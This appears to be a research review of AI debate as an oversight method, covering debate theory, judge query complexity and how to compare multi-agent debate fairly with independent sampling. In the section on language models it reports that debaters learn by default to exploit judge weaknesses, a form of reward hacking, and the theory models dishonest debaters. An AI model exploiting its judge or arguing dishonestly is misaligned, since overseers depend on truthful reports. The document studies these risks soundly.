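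Even if Alice is honest, Bob can make a true conclusion look unlikely by being slightly too doubtful about every subclaim, so the protocol requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

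Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. If a claim instead needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each could make the claim certain to be wrong, so ρ = 100. Mathematical proofs also depend on every step being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and using debate for the rest.

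If Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and can find a stable argument, honesty guarantees her a minimum average reward. If she can't find one, she may lose even when she is right. Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low whether or not her argument is stable, so when the protocol errs, it tends to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones.

The proof that Bob can do this shows that suitable estimates exist and need only moderately more computation than Alice uses, but its method for constructing them requires knowing the right answers. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about 65,000.

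### What the October 2026 protocol adds

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems without probability estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ, a measure of how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues from there.

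In the example of the studies, Alice says that two thirds of them support her, and Bob picks one of these. If her claim about the majority is false, she must have misreported at least a quarter of them, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported study. If Alice had relied on 50 studies out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob could reject her argument as too sensitive.

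Over d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so 191 debates would catch it with 95% probability. With 99 subclaims per claim, checking the whole tree would take about 970,000 checks. Sampling gives no such saving for a sum of 1,024 numbers, because each total depends on both halves, so ρ = 2 and ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If Bob can't tell which half is wrong, he does no better than someone checking numbers at random.

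Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions, and only if Bob's strategy adapts to Alice's. Li and colleagues prove their result for every individual question, and the honest strategy is best for each debater whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer than about ρᵈ human judgments if it treats them as a black box, with no knowledge of how people reach them.

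### What the judge reads and what the debaters write

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures the judge's workload in bits. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits. The first place the judge reads is fixed, and each bit read determines which of two places comes next. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 places. An input bit outside those places could never affect the verdict, so 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the bound by only three bits.

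The upper bounds describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one.

- By depth, the judge needs at most the circuit's depth plus one. The debaters trace a path from the output back to an input, and the judge reads the path and that input bit.
- By size, the judge needs at most log₂(size) + 3. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and its two inputs.

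A tree of 1,023 gates with a depth of ten can check whether 1,024 bits are all 1, so the depth bound is 11 bits. Ten bits would reach only 1,023 of the 1,024 places, so the judge needs exactly 11. The size bound is 13 bits, which is slightly worse here, but it is much better for long, narrow computations. For a computation with a depth of 1,024 and about a million gates, the depth bound is 1,025 bits and the size bound is 23.

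By the main theorem, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. For a million-bit input, the lower bound is around 20 queries, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude is enough however complex the problem. But if the circuit has n² gates, the bound based on circuit size is 43, and harder problems can need more.

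The judge reads only 43 bits in that debate, but Alice writes down a trillion gate values. Query complexity measures the judge's reading and doesn't count what the debaters write or compute, so it is almost no guide to the total work. The 43-bit figure also assumes that Bob can find the wrong gate, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' bound of ρᵈ, which applies when he can't. They note that doubly-efficient debate could cut the human judgments in their setting to one, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree.

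### What would have to hold for language models

These guarantees are all proved for idealized players. The PSPACE and query-complexity results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning move. The two protocols for stable arguments allow debaters with limited computing power, but still assume that the final human judgment is always correct.

That last assumption matters more when catching a lie takes many debates. Suppose the judge gets 5% of final checks wrong, and debates about a false claim end at a wrong subclaim one time in 64. An honest Alice would lose 5% of her debates and a dishonest one about 6.4%. A single loss would no longer prove that Alice was dishonest, and telling the two apart would take thousands of debates instead of 191.

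The split must also be valid, meaning that the right answers to the subclaims settle the claim. This is easy to check for a sum, but in ordinary language a debater can change the meaning of an earlier statement later in the debate. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement, which has no access to what came after that point. This is easy with a language model, because a program can rerun it from the earlier point in the transcript.

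Finally, models have to learn to play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI should focus on learning, since a proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) says that with current models and protocols, players learn by default to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the designer restricts them. Persuading a judge to accept the true solution also appeared much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes. Whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts is still unknown.

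## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Anyone testing a debate against independent samples has to decide how many samples to allow, which depends on which resource is held equal between the two methods. Suppose three debaters each give a first answer, then debate for two rounds, and a judge then makes one call.

### Ten calls and what they would buy

This debate takes ten calls. Assume the question and instructions take 200 tokens and every message, including the verdict, takes 300. After round 0, each debater reads the question and all three messages from the previous round, including its own. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) counts a debate's tokens the same way. The judge reads the question and all nine messages.

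| Step | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 3 | 3 × 200 = 600 | 900 |
| Round 1 | 3 | 3 × 1,100 = 3,300 | 900 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 3 × 1,100 = 3,300 | 900 |
| Judge | 1 | 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 | 300 |
| Total | 10 | 10,100 | 3,000 |

An independent sample uses 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens. SpaceXSI's *Key Information*, the price list for xAI's Grok models, gives $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for grok-4.20. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50 for the same amounts.

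| Resource held equal | The debate uses | One sample uses | Samples it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Money, at GPT-6 Astra's prices | 25.1 cents | 1.7 cents | 14 |
| Money, at grok-4.20's prices | 2.01 cents | 0.10 cents | 20 |
| Tokens read and written | 13,100 | 500 | 26 |

With a 2,000-token question, matching tokens would allow 13 samples instead of 26. If elapsed time is matched instead, any number of samples could run in parallel during the debate's four steps, or one model could think for about four times as long.

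Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of samples with the same token cost as a debate. In the notation used here, it is

k = N(1 + T) + TN(N − 1)r,

where r is the written share of a sample's tokens. With r = 300/500 = 0.6, the formula gives 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 samples. It leaves out the judge, worth 6.4 samples here, and the debaters' rereading of their own messages, worth 3.6. Adding both gives 26.2.

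*MADIAVE* (2025), for example, uses debate to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. Two debaters with T = 4 scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten samples from the same model. The paper acknowledges that debate reads more text but says the experiment can't reliably equalize this. The formula gives a reasonable correction of 10 + 8r samples, which is close to 10 for long inputs and up to 18 for short ones.

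### Proving a gain and ruling one out

The two budgets can differ, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the direction of the difference determines what a result can show. We can conclude that debate adds accuracy only if it beats a baseline that uses at least as much of the named resource. We can rule out a gain if a baseline matches debate's accuracy while using no more of that resource.

In the example, the debate would have to beat ten samples to show a gain at equal calls, and 27 to show one at equal tokens. If a vote on the three first answers matched the debate, that would count against the debate under either measure, because the vote uses fewer calls and tokens. Choi and colleagues could therefore use a five-call vote as evidence against debates of 15 calls or more. A tie on a small test sample doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either method.

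Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this kind of check to nine published studies. A multi-agent system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared against a baseline that used several samples. Only about 15 of those 53 original leads were larger than chance would explain. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so these proportions don't describe the whole literature.

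### Requirements for the experiment

Each of these requirements prevents a particular error.

1. Name the matched resource before seeing any results. One debate can justify 10, 14, 20 or 26 samples, and an experimenter who chooses afterwards can pick whichever gives the preferred result.
2. Count every call, including those of judges and summarizers. The judge in the example makes a tenth of the calls but uses almost a quarter of the tokens. Without its share, the control would get 19 samples instead of 26.
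3. Report input and output tokens separately, and list cached input on its own. Nobody can convert a single total into money. Grok-4.20's price for cached input is $0.20 per million tokens instead of $1.25, and debates repeat much of their input.
4. Give both sides the same evidence and tools. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each of five debaters saw only some of the clues. Debate scored 18.2%, against 1.0% for a vote over 30 samples with the same partial views and nearly the same token use. But guessing would have scored 25%, and one call with all the clues scored 92.5%.
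5. Tune both sides with equal effort, on questions that don't count toward the final score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs that had no real advantage. A naive procedure that ignored the cost of the search certified a false gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested one.
6. Use one rule to extract answers, break ties and score blanks. Ferreira and colleagues took the last answer in each response, because debaters often quote a peer's answer before giving their own. A program that took the first would often score the wrong debater's answer.
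7. Check whether either side runs into a length limit. In Ferreira and colleagues' GPQA test, the limit on thinking tokens left as few as 60% of some models' independent samples with a readable answer. Raising it added up to 34 points to the vote.
8. Run both methods on the same questions and report the uncertainty of the difference between them. Separate error bars for each method ignore the fact that both find many of the same questions easy or hard.

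### A benchmark with separate accounts

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) meet the third requirement in *M3MAD-Bench*. They compared three debate methods with single answers and self-consistency on 13 datasets, using 500 questions from each, and recorded input tokens, output tokens and running time separately. They took the times from GPT-4o-mini's API because speeds on their own hardware varied. The debates used far more tokens and time than single answers for small gains in accuracy.

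The comparison did not match call budgets, because each method kept its published settings. Self-consistency used five samples, while Du and colleagues' protocol used three debaters and two rounds, which makes six or nine calls, depending on whether the two rounds include the first answers. Across five models and seven text datasets, debate averaged 62.2% and self-consistency 61.6%. A lead of 0.6 points over a method with fewer calls can't show that debate does better with the same number of calls.

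The image tasks show why the prompts need equal care. With GPT-4o-mini, debate averaged 43.7% and self-consistency 39.9%, but a single direct answer scored 44.3%. On questions about pathology images, a direct answer scored 39.6%, a single chain of thought 14.4%, self-consistency 18.0% and debate 29.4%. Self-consistency took a vote over five chains of thought, so it probably did badly because of the prompt that produced them. A vote over direct answers would have been a better control.

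Li, Duan and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand. They classified 65% as "collective delusion", in which debaters reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and 17% as "selection failure", in which a right answer appeared but the final step did not choose it. In the rest, a correct debater gave in to the others or the discussion deteriorated.

These figures describe how debates fail, but not how often debate causes the failure. If all three debaters start with the same mistake, a vote on their first answers fails too. A sample of failures also leaves out every question on which debate corrected a wrong majority. To measure the harm, an experimenter would need the vote on the first answers for all the questions, including those the debate got right.

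### Which control answers which question

| Question | Control | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Did the exchange improve on the first answers? | A vote on the round 0 answers | Use the debate's own first answers |
| Would more samples have done as well? | A vote over independent samples | Same models in the same proportions, with at least the debate's budget |
| Did peers help, or just another attempt? | Revision without peers | Same number of revisions and a similar prompt |
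| Did the content of the messages matter? | Messages about other questions | Same length as the real messages |
| Did the judge already know the answer? | The judge alone | Same model, question and evidence |
| Was it worth forming a team? | The best single member | Whole budget for one model, chosen on separate questions |
| Would longer thinking have been enough? | One long chain of thought | An equal allowance, with a record of how much the model used |

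Free-text answers can't be settled by a simple vote, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests generating several independent drafts and using one more model call to write the answer from all of them. If this works as well as a debate that uses the same number of tokens, the additional rounds were unnecessary.

Choosing a different control can reverse a conclusion. *The Cost of Consensus* tested one model with ten times the usual output allowance and instructions to try several approaches and check its work. The table compares the result for Qwen2.5 7B with its earlier scores for debate and for revision without peers.

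| Method | GSM-Hard accuracy | Tokens | MMLU-Hard accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain of thought | 43.5% | 630 | 66.7% | 619 |
| Revision without peers | 61.0% | 5,396 | 66.7% | 6,170 |
| Debate | 58.8% | 18,240 | 60.7% | 17,401 |

On GSM-Hard, comparing debate only with the long chain of thought would show debate ahead by 15 points, but that lead disappears when debate is compared with revision without peers. On MMLU-Hard, the long chain beat debate with about 1/28 of the tokens, so no further matching is needed to rule out a gain from debate there. On both benchmarks, the model stopped well before using its full allowance, so the test doesn't show what 18,000 tokens of continuous thinking would achieve.

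### How many questions a two-point gap requires

When both methods answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. Let d be the share of such questions and g the true gap in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²)/g²

questions. For a two-point gap, g = 0.02. If the methods differ on 10% of questions, n is about 1,950. If they differ on 5%, it is about 970, and if they differ on 20%, about 3,900. Testing the methods on separate sets of questions would take about 6,000 for each, assuming accuracies of 80% and 82%.

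In a typical result on 2,000 questions, only the debate would get 120 right and only the vote would get 80 right. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers like these, compares those two numbers. The difference of 40 is 40/√200 = 2.8 standard errors, which is clearly significant.

Most debate experiments are too small to reliably detect small differences between methods. If exactly one of two methods is right on 10% of questions, the smallest gap that a test of 100 questions can reliably detect is about 8.5 points. It is about four points for the 500 questions in each M3MAD-Bench dataset and 2.4 for the full GSM8K test set of 1,319. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions had a five-point margin of error, which implies that reliably detecting a two-point gap would take about 3,200 questions. Running more models on the same 100 questions helps less than it seems to,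 because the result still depends on which questions the experimenter drew.

### When a parsing failure looks like persuasion

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied models that judge other models' responses. In one experiment, two judges chose the better of two responses and then debated for up to three rounds. The test set, LLMBar, contains 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges. When Qwen3 1.7B debated one of three much stronger models, final accuracy was 29 to 32 points higher than in the first round. When the two judges came from the same model family or were both top models, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 5 points.

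When the program that read the verdicts couldn't interpret a response, it recorded A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. It didn't save the raw responses or record which ones it couldn't interpret.

This rule can raise measured accuracy even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. Suppose A is right for half the pairs and a judge picks the right response 90% of the time, but the program can't read 40% of its first verdicts. The measured accuracy is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. If the judge repeats its verdicts in a readable format in the next round, measured accuracy rises to 90%. This would produce a 30-point rise only if three quarters of the first verdicts were unreadable, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though nobody can tell how much it explains without the logs.

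Yang and colleagues therefore treat the debate results as a reason to keep better records, not as evidence that deliberation works. The records they want kept include the raw outputs, whether the program could read each one, and the verdict after every round. When comparing single judges, they used only the pairs on which both judges gave a readable verdict. This removes differences in coverage, but it can also hide how often a method produces unusable answers. A second score that counts unreadable answers as wrong would reveal this problem.

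The table of controls suggests another explanation, that the weaker judge copied the stronger one. Qwen3 4B's debates with GLM-5.1 ended at 89.7% accuracy, up 24.3 points, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% judging alone. Even if every recorded change was genuine, the debates were no more accurate than GLM-5.1 alone.

A judge's verdict can also depend on which response comes first. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts and Qwen3 1.7B changed 32.0%. A debate with a judge should therefore present the sides in both orders, or at least in random order, and the budget should include any extra judge calls.

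### Testing a closed multi-agent model

Commercial systems can hide most of what these controls require. xAI's grok-4.20-multi-agent runs either 4 or 16 agents under a single model name. According to SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation page for this beta feature, the agents discuss the request and a leader combines their findings into the final answer. The user pays for all the tokens that the leader and the other agents read, write or use for reasoning, and for all their tool calls. By default, the user sees only the leader's tool calls and answer. A setting adds the other agents' work to the response, but in encrypted form, for the system to use in a later turn.

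An outside user can still run a fair test of the whole product. The single-agent reasoning version of grok-4.20 has the same prices, and each response from the multi-agent model includes its usage. Suppose four-agent requests in a trial run average 30,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, including reasoning. At the listed prices, without caching, each request costs 6.75 cents. If one call to the single-agent model uses 500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, it costs 0.81 cents. Eight samples then cost slightly less than the multi-agent request, and nine cost slightly more. The product would have to beat nine samples to prove a gain at equal cost. If eight samples did as well as the product, that would be evidence against a gain.

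Money is the safest resource to match here, because the user can check it against the bill. Tran and Kiela found another provider's count of thinking tokens too unreliable to match on. Both sides should have the same built-in tools or none. The total should include web searches, which cost $5 per thousand calls. The user can also time the responses, compare 4 agents with 16, and, for open-ended requests, compare the product with several single-agent drafts merged by one more call. Both sides should run over the same few days, because the feature is in beta and its behavior may change.

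None of this can show whether the discussion itself helped. The user can't take a vote of the agents' first answers, count corrective and harmful flips, or tell whether another agent had the right answer when the leader gave a wrong one. The user also can't remove the messages while keeping the agents, or give the leader the same drafts without the discussion. The documentation doesn't specify the number of rounds or calls, or what the agents read from one another, so it isn't clear that the process is a debate in the sense used here. A win over nine samples would be a good reason to buy the product for similar questions, but only SpaceXSI has the records needed to explain the win.
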